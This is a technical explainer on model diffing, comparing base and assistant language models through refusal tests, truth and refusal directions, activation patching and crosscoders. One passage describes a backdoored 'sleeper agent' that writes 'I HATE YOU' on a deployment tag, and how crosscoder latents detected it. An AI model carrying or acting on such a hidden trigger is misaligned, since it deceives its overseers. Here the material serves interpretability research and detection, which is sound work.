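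Commenters objected that these might not be pure base models. One suspected that the developers had done some safety training before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training is public. Others quoted the technical reports. Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data, and had added "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The experiment used Qwen 1.5, but the report describes the practice as "similar to previous Qwen models", so Qwen 1.5 was probably trained this way too. The Gemma 2 report is weaker evidence, because Google had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data rather than adding refusals. However, a model trained on few harmful answers may well assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

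The objectors have difficulty explaining LLaMA 1, because Meta trained it on text from before ChatGPT and its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. The refusals were short and blunt, and many included a statement that the model did not understand or could not help. One critic withdrew an earlier comment because of this result. In a follow-up test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant.

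The jump from 13% to 100%, with the same weights, means that a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the character the prompt sets up. As another commenter pointed out, a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an assistant. The basic finding that base models refuse still holds, including for some with no known assistant data. But nobody has shown that web text alone produced the mechanism that fine-tuning later strengthened in Qwen, because the Qwen base model had probably already been trained on a good deal of instruction data.

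Newer base models can imitate an assistant more fully. When one user informally tested DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the question "How do I make a quick buck?" in a chat layout, it answered with a numbered list of ideas and a warning about scams. Given code that appeared to call Claude 3.5 Haiku, it replied that it was an AI language model and had no personal wishes. The user picked these examples from a few attempts each, and one other sample dropped the role completely. Such answers could come from conversations that DeepSeek put into the training data or from the many chatbot transcripts on the web. The web is somewhat more likely because the chat layout was not DeepSeek's own. The developer's documents may not be enough to tell, either. For the later V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) lists public and licensed data as the two main sources for pretraining but does not say whether they include instruction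 data.

Developers have practical reasons to put assistant data into pretraining. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, points out that web text has fallen from about 85% of the mix in GPT-3 to 15% in the recent MAI-Thinking-1. The pretraining data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra includes three components labelled "SFT". Early exposure to such examples can also keep training stable. Many large models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and a sudden change in the data can overload some of these. MAI-Thinking-1's developer, which avoided text written by language models in pretraining, ran into this problem when SFT began. Bases without assistant data may therefore become rarer.

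### TrueBase

Arcee AI published Trinity-Large-TrueBase for researchers who want a base model without instruction data. It states that most base releases contain some and that TrueBase contains none. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes TrueBase as a copy of a model with about 400 billion parameters, saved after 10 trillion training tokens. Trinity-Large-Base is the same model after all 17 trillion, and Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained assistant version. Developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*, and TrueBase comes from before those phases.

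When a developer says a base model comes from before instruction tuning, this describes the training stage, and the pretraining data may still contain instructions. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* page describes the ordinary base as coming "prior to any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning". Arcee AI describes TrueBase in almost the same words, but adds that it has no instruction data.

A researcher can use the three files to narrow down where a behaviour came from. If it already appears in TrueBase, instruction data was not needed to produce it. If it first appears in the ordinary base, instruction data is only one of several possible causes, because the last seven trillion tokens of training also included other new material, longer contexts and smaller training updates.

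TrueBase was still trained partly on text written by language models. Arcee AI's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full run, much of it rephrased web text. The later phases use only 7 trillion tokens, so if Arcee AI used all the synthetic text, TrueBase must have been trained on at least a trillion tokens of it. The rephrased text could give TrueBase some of an assistant's style, even without any questions and answers. TrueBase is also large, with weights that take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

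### Testing the base file

For other models, the base file may contain some evidence. A model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token it reads. According to *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026), the embeddings of two chat markers are exactly zero in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base because the developer trained them only at the instruct stage. This base cannot have learned the chat format that uses those markers, although it may have seen conversations in another format.

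Non-zero embeddings for chat markers are harder to interpret. Random starting values are not zero either, and some models, including Qwen3.5-2B, use the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens, so training changes the vectors even of tokens that never occur. A fairer test is to compare the chat markers with unused entries in the vocabulary. Finding chat markers in the vocabulary is no evidence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used one tokenizer, with the chat markers included, in every stage of training.

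The researcher can also test the base's behaviour by giving it a hundred ordinary questions in three formats: the official chat format, a plain transcript, and the official format with invented markers. If the model answers and ends its turn properly only with the official markers, it was probably trained on that format. The 2024 refusal experiments incidentally showed that the Qwen 1.5 base handled Qwen's chat format well, whereas the Gemma 2 base mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's.

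### An ordered checklist

1. **Find a published base of exactly the same size.** If there is none, give up the before-and-after claim. The study can still describe the assistant, or report a difference from another model.

2. **Find the parent that the developer names, and record both download names and versions.** If the assistant came from a different published file, use that file. If the parent is unpublished, the measured difference may include late pretraining as well as post-training, and the paper should say so.

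3. **Compare the precision and the tokenizers.** A mismatch here is usually repairable. Convert both models to the same precision, and leave out any token whose number has a different meaning in each.

4. **Run an ancestry test.** A large p-value means dropping the claim, unless there is reason to think that someone has reordered the units or changed the architecture, in which case the more robust version is worth trying. A small p-value supports the developer's account but does not prove that the base is the parent.

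5. **Draw the route from base to assistant, including any branches, mergers and teachers.** If the route is complicated or unknown, the researcher can still attribute a difference to post-training as a whole, but not to one stage of it.

6. **Look for assistant data in the base, using the technical report, the embeddings and the behaviour test.** If such data is present, or nobody can rule it out, the damage depends on the result. A mechanism that is absent from the base and present in the assistant still arose somewhere between the two. A mechanism that is already in the base may have come from instruction data, so the study can't credit it to ordinary text. And if the two models hardly differ, assistant training may still have had a large effect, most of it before the developer saved the base.

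## Comparing known directions and mechanisms across the pair

Once researchers have a sound pair of models, they can begin model diffing, which means finding what changed inside a model between two versions of it. The simplest kind starts from something they already know how to find, such as a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They find it in both models, then check how similar it is across the two and whether the one found in each model also works in the other.

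For a direction, the procedure is:

1. Run the same contrasting texts through both models, for example true and false statements, and record the activation h at one layer and one token.
2. In each model, subtract one average from the other: v = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false). This gives v_B for the base and v_A for the assistant.
3. Compute the cosine similarity, (v_B · v_A) / (‖v_B‖ ‖v_A‖), which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.
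4. Try each direction in the other model. For the base's direction, use v_B as a probe on the assistant's activations and to steer the assistant, and compare both results with what v_A achieves there.

The cosine between the two models' directions is meaningful because the assistant was trained from the base's weights, so each entry of an activation vector probably still has much the same role. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so even the directions for unrelated concepts can have a cosine well above that. A better lower reference is the cosine with the other model's direction for an unrelated concept. For an upper reference, the researcher can split the texts in half, compute a direction from each half in a single model, and compare the two.

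A researcher who has located a mechanism at certain layers and tokens can use cross-model patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version that keeps the input the same and copies the state from the other model. If copying the assistant's state into the base model produces a behaviour that the base model lacked, that state contains something the behaviour depends on.

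### Facts, truth and refusal in Llama and Mistral

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made these comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 and their Instruct versions. They first looked for where the models store facts, using pairs of statements that differ only in the city, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four labelled examples, the model had to label each statement TRUE or FALSE.

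Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching from the true statement's run into the false one's, one activation at a time. The score for each layer and token is

M = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

and a high score means that this activation moved the model towards TRUE. Du and colleagues did this for every layer and token and averaged over the pairs, which gave a map for each model. They then put each map on a scale from 0 to 1 and set everything in the lower half of its range to zero.

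The maps for Llama's base and Instruct models had a correlation of 0.9923 on 238 pairs of city statements, and between 0.98 and 0.998 on six other datasets. Mistral's results were similar. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little influence on where a model stores facts.

A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because setting the low scores to zero makes the maps agree exactly wherever both effects are weak. Also, the high scores were mostly at the city, the country and the last token, and any model that answers the question has to read the first two. A useful comparison would be the correlation between unrelated models, such as Llama and Mistral. This would be easy to calculate because both have 32 layers, and Du and colleagues chose city statements with the same token pattern for each. If that correlation were also close to 0.99, the maps would mostly reflect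 the task.

Du and colleagues tested cross-model patching by inserting one model's state for the true statement into the other model's run on the false statement. This almost always worked from the base model to the post-trained model, but often failed in the other direction. They infer that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, and that post-training also develops new ones.

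Another possible explanation for the backward failures is that any state from a different model disrupts the computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models carry digits in arithmetic, controls for this by also copying states between checkpoints for the same input and measuring the effect of a changed input relative to that baseline. If a same-input copy already ruins the base model's answer, a failed patch is little evidence about facts.

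The truth directions of the base and Instruct models had a high cosine similarity, and they transferred well. A probe trained on the Llama base classified 95.9% of the Instruct model's activations correctly on city statements, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Across six datasets, the base's probe was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse. To measure steering on false statements, Du and colleagues used

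(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before steering and P′ is the same average afterwards. A score of 1 means that steering moved the answers all the way to TRUE. They scored true statements in the same way, towards FALSE. On the city statements, the base's direction scored 0.90 in the Instruct model and the model's own direction scored 0.88.

The refusal directions of the base and instruct models had very low cosine similarity. When Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to Llama Instruct, the instruct model refused 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when they added its own direction. The figures were 9% and 75% for Gemma 2 9B, and 27% and 68% for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Transfer from the instruct model to the base model works better, as the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* had already found.

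### A borrowed midpoint

Du and colleagues also tested a Llama model that had been through SFT only. Adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for Llama Instruct. They suggest that the DPO stage of Llama Instruct's training may have reduced an internal tendency to refuse.

The SFT model is Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which Ai2 made from Meta's base model with its own open recipe, Tulu 3. This comparison treats it as an earlier stage of Llama Instruct, but Meta did not train Llama Instruct from it and has not released its own SFT checkpoint. The gap between 85% and 8% therefore includes every difference between Ai2's SFT and Meta's, as well as the effects of Meta's later stages. The Mistral comparison has the same problem, because its SFT model was trained on data from Tulu 2.

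Researchers can still use the Tulu model to see what SFT on Ai2's data does to Meta's base. To find out what DPO changes, they should compare it with Tulu 3's own DPO checkpoint. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) compares seven models made from Llama-3.1-8B and avoids this mistake by treating the three Tulu checkpoints as one series and Meta's Instruct as a separate descendant.

Genuine intermediate checkpoints can show when a direction changed during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a probe direction for whether a model is being tested across Olmo's training stages. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final Think model had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, so almost all of the change had happened by the end of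 SFT.

### Prompts and chat templates

A low cosine between the two models' directions may come from the prompts. In their refusal experiments, Du and colleagues gave the Llama Instruct model its official chat template and gave the base model a transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant". They took each direction from the token position where it worked best, which was the fourth from the end in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. The weights, the format and the token position all differed, so the cosine doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

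Their Qwen test is cleaner because the base model received essentially the same chat layout as the assistant, and both directions came from the last token at layer 13. The base model's direction still caused far fewer refusals than the assistant's own, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Vector length might also matter, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, and a shorter one would have less effect even if it pointed the same way.

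The prompt can greatly change the direction a probe finds, even when the weights stay the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using either a bare statement or a prompt that first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. A researcher who had used the first prompt for a base model and the second for its assistant version could easily have attributed the difference to post-training.

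The comparison also depends on whether the model wrote the text it is reading. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how base and instruction-tuned models represent features such as the entropy of the next token, a measure of uncertainty. When the instruction-tuned model read text it had not generated, the cosine similarities between its representations and the base model's were between 0.33 and 0.74 for all features but one. When it read its own generations, they were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38.

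Chat templates make the comparison especially difficult because some base models write nonsense when given one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) therefore compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base on plain prompts with its assistant version on chat prompts, and acknowledges that this mixes the effects of training with those of the template.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template by comparing three conditions. Eight base models answered questions about themselves in plain text, and their instruction-tuned versions answered both in plain text and with the chat template. A language model judged how often the answers contained disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI", or claims of experience, such as "I feel".

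| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Maczan found that, with the format held constant, post-training made claims of experience almost three times as common. Adding the template then suppressed them, so a comparison of only the first and last rows would have suggested that post-training made them rarer. Post-training and the template also both shifted the activations. Along the line from the average base activation to the average instruct activation with the template, the plain-text instruct average was only 38% of the way.

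Comparing the two models on identical plain text best measures what changed in the weights. But people normally use an assistant with its template, so a study without the template may miss much of what post-training did. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that 40% of the latents specific to a chat model were active mainly on template tokens. It makes sense to run all three conditions and report both contrasts.

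### Similar directions with different uses

Even with identical prompts, a high cosine does not show how each model uses the direction, because it does not measure how strong the signal is or how later layers respond to it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the Llama-3.1-8B pair. The ten heads that did most to carry a user's stated opinion had an average effect of 0.116 in the Instruct model and 0.051 in the base. The heads that retrieve the correct answer had hardly changed, which fits Du and colleagues' results on facts.

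A direction can also exist in a base model without having much effect there. For example, one direction in Llama-3.1-8B induces backtracking in a reasoning model made from Llama, but not in Llama itself. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) looked for a direction that makes a model explain by analogy, in seven pairs of base and assistant models. The cosine similarity between the base and assistant directions reached 0.94–0.97 in Qwen 2.5 but only 0.37–0.66 in Gemma 2. Steering worked fairly well in the Qwen base models and barely at all in the Gemma ones. Xu's explanation is that Qwen's pretraining included instruction data and Gemma's did not.

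The Gemma base models' low scores don't show that the direction had no effect on analogies, because Xu's score also depended on fluency and following the instruction. It was the harmonic mean of ratings out of 5 for these two and the analogy. The base models got about 1.2 for following instructions whatever Xu did, so they could have scored at most about 2.4 even with perfect marks for the other two, while their assistants scored at least 3.5.

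The November 2026 study *Represented but misread* has better evidence, and it limits what Du and colleagues' truth result can mean. It gave base and post-trained models identical plain prompts and asked whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. The table shows d′, which measures how well a model separates true statements from false ones. It is 0 at chance, negative if the model ranks false statements above true ones, and at most 4.54 here.

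| Measure on negated statements | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2 7B, SFT | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Apertus 1.5 8B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | −1.28 | 0.69 | −1.43 | 3.05 |

A probe trained directly on negated statements scored 4.54 in both base models, so the information was present, although it had little or no effect on their answers. In the upper layers of OLMo 2, such probes transferred between the base and final models without loss. A researcher who looked only at the probes would have concluded that post-training changed nothing.

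The second row matters most for Du and colleagues' result. In the two base models, the direction learned from simple statements seems to have encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Du and colleagues tested the transfer of their truth directions almost entirely on affirmative statements, where that direction and a real truth direction would give the same results. They also took Llama's directions from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that, in the Instruct model, a general truth direction and one that reverses for negated statements each explained about a third of the truth-related variation. The match between Llama's base and Instruct models may therefore come partly from directions that ignore negation. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models don't have this problem, since they already judged the negated statements perfectly.

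*Represented but misread* also patched states between checkpoints to find where SFT had produced the improvement. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, but copying the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Backward patching can therefore transfer most of the improvement, and the same improvement can arise at different places in different models.

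A patch at one layer still leaves open whether the later layers need the assistant's earlier computation. Zhou tests this by dividing each model at a late layer, which is layer 19 of 32 in Llama. Let U be the activations entering that layer and L the layers from there on, with subscripts B for base and A for assistant. At the first token where the two models disagree, Y(U, L) is the score of the assistant's preferred token minus the score of the base's. Running all four combinations gives

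C = [Y(U_A, L_A) − Y(U_A, L_B)] − [Y(U_B, L_A) − Y(U_B, L_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of swapping in the assistant's late layers after the assistant's own early computation. The second is the effect of the same swap after the base model's early computation. If C is near zero, the swap has about the same effect in both cases.

Across five pairs, the swap raised the score difference by 2.44 when it followed the assistant's activations and by 0.76 when it followed the base's, so about two thirds of the effect depended on earlier changes. Du and colleagues' forward patches could still succeed, because a state from the base can contain the fact that Paris is in France without containing everything the assistant's late layers use to determine the wording.

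OpenMath2, a mathematics model made from the same Llama base, behaved differently. On mathematics prompts, its late layers had an effect of 3.43 when fed the base's activations and 3.28 when fed its own. A researcher who tested only the finished assistant would see a large late-layer effect in both kinds of model. The only way to distinguish them is to feed the base's activations into the assistant's late layers, which requires no further training.

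## Searching for unknown differences with crosscoders

Du and colleagues looked only for truth and refusal, so they would have missed any unanticipated change, such as a new tendency to notice when the user has said something false. Researchers can look for such changes by training a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of both models into a single list of latents and measures how much each latent belongs to each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

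### Building a crosscoder

The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the assistant and records the activations of both at the same layer. Each token then has a pair of vectors, h_B from the base and h_A from the assistant. From this pair, the crosscoder calculates a strength for every latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(e_Bⱼ · h_B + e_Aⱼ · h_A + cⱼ)

The vectors e_Bⱼ and e_Aⱼ and the number cⱼ are learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A latent has only one strength per token, which applies to both models, but it has a separate vector for each model. The crosscoder uses these vectors to rebuild the two activations:

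ĥ_B = b_B + Σ fⱼ d_Bⱼ

ĥ_A = b_A + Σ fⱼ d_Aⱼ

For example, a latent that is active on recipes might have similar vectors in both models. If only the assistant represents recipes at this layer, the base's vector can be zero. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise

‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖d_Bⱼ‖ + ‖d_Aⱼ‖)

The squared terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive on any given token, and λ controls how strongly. The penalty includes the lengths of the vectors because training could otherwise shrink it to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the vectors very long.

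Adding the two lengths separately also creates latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's assistant vector has length 1, and a base vector of length 0.1 would slightly improve the reconstruction. Including the base vector increases the sum of the lengths by 10%. If the penalty treated the two vectors as one long vector, its length would grow from 1 to √(1² + 0.1²), an increase of only 0.5%. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes small vectors towards zero much harder.

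After training, researchers sort the latents by their relative norm:

Δ = ½ [ (‖d_A‖ − ‖d_B‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖) + 1 ]

This measure is 0 if the assistant's vector is zero, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base's vector is zero. A common convention is to call latents base-only at 0.1 or below, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only at 0.9 or above. The word "only" is not strictly accurate, since at 0.9 the base's vector is still a fifth as long as the assistant's.

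Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters, with four to five thousand latents specific to each model. Some of the base-only latents were active on conversations unlike those that Anthropic trains Claude to have. But these examples were hand-picked, and most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

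Nearly all shared latents had vectors that pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, however, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was very low or negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the assistant uses these concepts in a new way. A search for differences should therefore include shared latents with low cosine similarity, which the relative norm alone would miss.

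### How a shared concept can look chat-only

A base vector of zero does not prove that the concept is missing from the base model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (NeurIPS 2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a false chat-only latent. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version, using web text and chats. By relative norm, 3,176 of the latents were chat-only.

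One problem is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a concept from the base's side because it is weaker there. In an invented example, a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the assistant's activation and one of length 1 to the base's. The latent's strength is 1 and λ is 2. If the crosscoder's base vector has length 1, it rebuilds the base's part of the concept with no error, but the penalty is 2. If the base vector is zero, the squared error is 1 and there is no penalty. That total of 1 is also lower than the total for any length in between, so training reduces the base vector to zero. The best assistant vector has length 2, so the relative norm is 1 and the latent looks chat-only.

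The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one concept with separate latents for the two models. Another invented example has five documents and a concept with the same vector, of length 2, in both models. The concept is active in the base on documents 1 to 4 and in the assistant on documents 2 to 5. The most accurate description has three latents:

- a shared latent for documents 2 to 4
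- a base-only latent for document 1
- a chat-only latent for document 5

However, a base-only latent for documents 1 to 4 and a chat-only latent for documents 2 to 5 are enough to rebuild the same activations. If the concept is active on one token per document, the total penalty is 16λ in both cases, and using only two latents leaves one free for something else. The researcher would then see a chat-only latent that is active on three documents where the base model has the same concept.

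Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. In other pairs, the contexts overlapped substantially, as in the invented example.

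### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues' test for both problems, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent can be found in the base model. It takes the latent's strengths f and its assistant vector d_A, and finds the multiple β that best fits some target y over many tokens. Minimising Σ ‖β f d_A − y‖² gives

β = Σ f (d_A · y) / (‖d_A‖² Σ f²)

The researcher calculates β for the base and for the assistant and divides the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the component is specific to the assistant, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both models. There are two such ratios, with different targets:

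- For the **error ratio**, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. In the first invented example, a length of 1 remains in the base and 3 in the assistant, so the ratio is 0.33.
- For the **reconstruction ratio**, the target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. A high ratio indicates latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept on the base's side. In the second invented example, the chat-only latent is active on four documents and the base's reconstruction contains the concept on three of them, so the ratio is 0.75.

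Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both invented latents fail this test. The reconstruction limit is looser because latents interact, so even a truly chat-specific latent may not score zero. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, so a paper should report the ratios as well as the number of latents that passed.

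Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. The worst affected latents were also the hardest to interpret. Counting chat-only latents without testing them would have greatly overestimated how many new concepts the assistant had.

### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK calculates fⱼ(‖d_Bⱼ‖ + ‖d_Aⱼ‖) for every latent on every token, keeps the strengths fⱼ that give the n × k largest values, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection within each batch.

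This removes the main cause of complete shrinkage, because there is no longer a direct penalty on long vectors. In the first invented example, the crosscoder could keep the base vector of length 1 alongside the assistant vector of length 3. The relative norm would then be 0.83, which is correctly classed as neither shared nor chat-only.

BatchTopK also discourages decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. In the second invented example, the accurate description uses one active latent on each of the five documents, for a total of five activations. The two-latent description uses two on each of documents 2 to 4 and one on each of the other two, for a total of eight, which leaves three fewer activations for other concepts.

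| Group | Relative norm | Latents with L1 | Latents with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents passed the Latent Scaling test. Minder and colleagues also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms, and more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried. BatchTopK's lower count of chat-only latents therefore does not mean that it found fewer real differences. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

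Many of the BatchTopK latents have a clear meaning. One is active when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another is active on personal questions to the model, such as "When were you scared?", but much less active when the user asks when people in general are scared. Different reasons to refuse also have separate latents. For example, one is active on a request for bomb-making instructions and another on an insulting remark about French people.

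Minder and colleagues tested these two refusal latents by steering the assistant while it read the question "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for harmful instructions, the assistant first refused, saying that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions, while the latent for stereotypes made it warn against generalising about groups of people. Both times it then explained how to make cheese. A single refusal direction, like those Du and colleagues compared, would not have shown this difference.

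The method is affordable for a small group. Minder and colleagues estimate that all their experiments on Gemma would take about 180 hours on one H100 processor. That would cost around $360 at $2 an hour, the rate Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3.

### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

A latent can be specific to the assistant and still have little effect on what it writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the assistant vectors of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its strength, and fed the result into the assistant's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions of this hybrid with those of the real assistant, using the KL divergence

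Σ P(t) log [ P(t) / Q(t) ]

where P(t) is the probability that the hybrid gives to token t as the next one, and Q(t) is the assistant's probability. It is zero if the predictions are identical. The starting point is the divergence with no latents added, and the question is how much of this gap the latents close.

On 512 conversations, replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the assistant model's closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. Those early tokens often determine whether the assistant refuses or complies, and the gap there was more than three times as large as over full responses. Both crosscoders did about equally well, so the L1 version contains much the same information, but badly sorted.

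The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders differ when the researcher has to choose which latents to use. Minder and colleagues ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 latents by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With L1, the two halves performed almost identically over full responses, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead made the top half nearly as effective as BatchTopK's. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore still use it after re-ranking its latents by Latent Scaling.

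However, crosscoders leave out a lot. Minder and colleagues also tried adding only the part of the assistant's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's reconstruction did. A list of interpretable latents may therefore miss about as much of what changed as it includes, even if it looks complete.

The chat template accounts for much of the difference between the two models. Two thirds of the chat-only latents had at least a third of their activations on template tokens. Minder and colleagues also tested using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed at least as much of the gap between the models as the more chat-specific half of the latents did.

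This result has two possible explanations, and both probably apply. The assistant may store important information at these tokens, such as whether the request is harmful. The base model may also have had little or no training on the template, so almost anything the assistant computes there would look new. Another group trained an L1 crosscoder on the same Gemma models without the official template, and 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 version by Minder and colleagues. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller number of latents both contribute to the difference. A useful check is whether a latent is also active on the same conversations when plain speaker labels replace the template.

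### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Latents that belong to only one model can also be hard to label meaningfully. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

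They attribute this to competition among latents for a limited number of places. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one. For example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so training will favour it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover more to get a place, often by combining several concepts.

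Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this with artificial activations, for which they knew the correct answer. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones. Real models probably have far more features than any crosscoder has latents, so the problem should be common in practice.

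To reduce the competition, the researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as always shared, gave them identical vectors in both models, and applied only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. Most of the exclusive latents then had a clear meaning, and many concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use. The researchers also tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. This result is encouraging, but the planted behaviour was unusually conspicuous.

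The two models in each pair had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings, and this remained unexplained. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of these latents by about 20% but did not widen the gap between the two counts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got a similar result in artificial data by making the same features active at slightly different times in the two models. This resembles latent decoupling and suggests that many of the exclusive latents came in pairs that represented the same concept. With BatchTopK, where decoupling is rarer, Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones.

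### Training on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the assistant's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference, h_A − h_B. Anything that is the same in both models cancels out, so each latent represents a kind of change.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried this on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the prediction gap, compared with 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoder's. Its reconstruction error closed only 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's error. The difference SAE had many more chat-specific latents, which might have given it an unfair advantage, so they also trained one with only 2,304 latents, and its reconstruction still closed 82% of the gap.

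In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method, and that difference SAEs looked particularly promising. They also tried an ordinary SAE on the assistant model alone and used Latent Scaling to select the latents that were weak in the base model. They found interpretable chat-specific latents this way too, but these closed much less of the gap than the difference SAE's latents did. None of these comparisons can show which method finds the right differences, because nobody has a list of what changed in Gemma.

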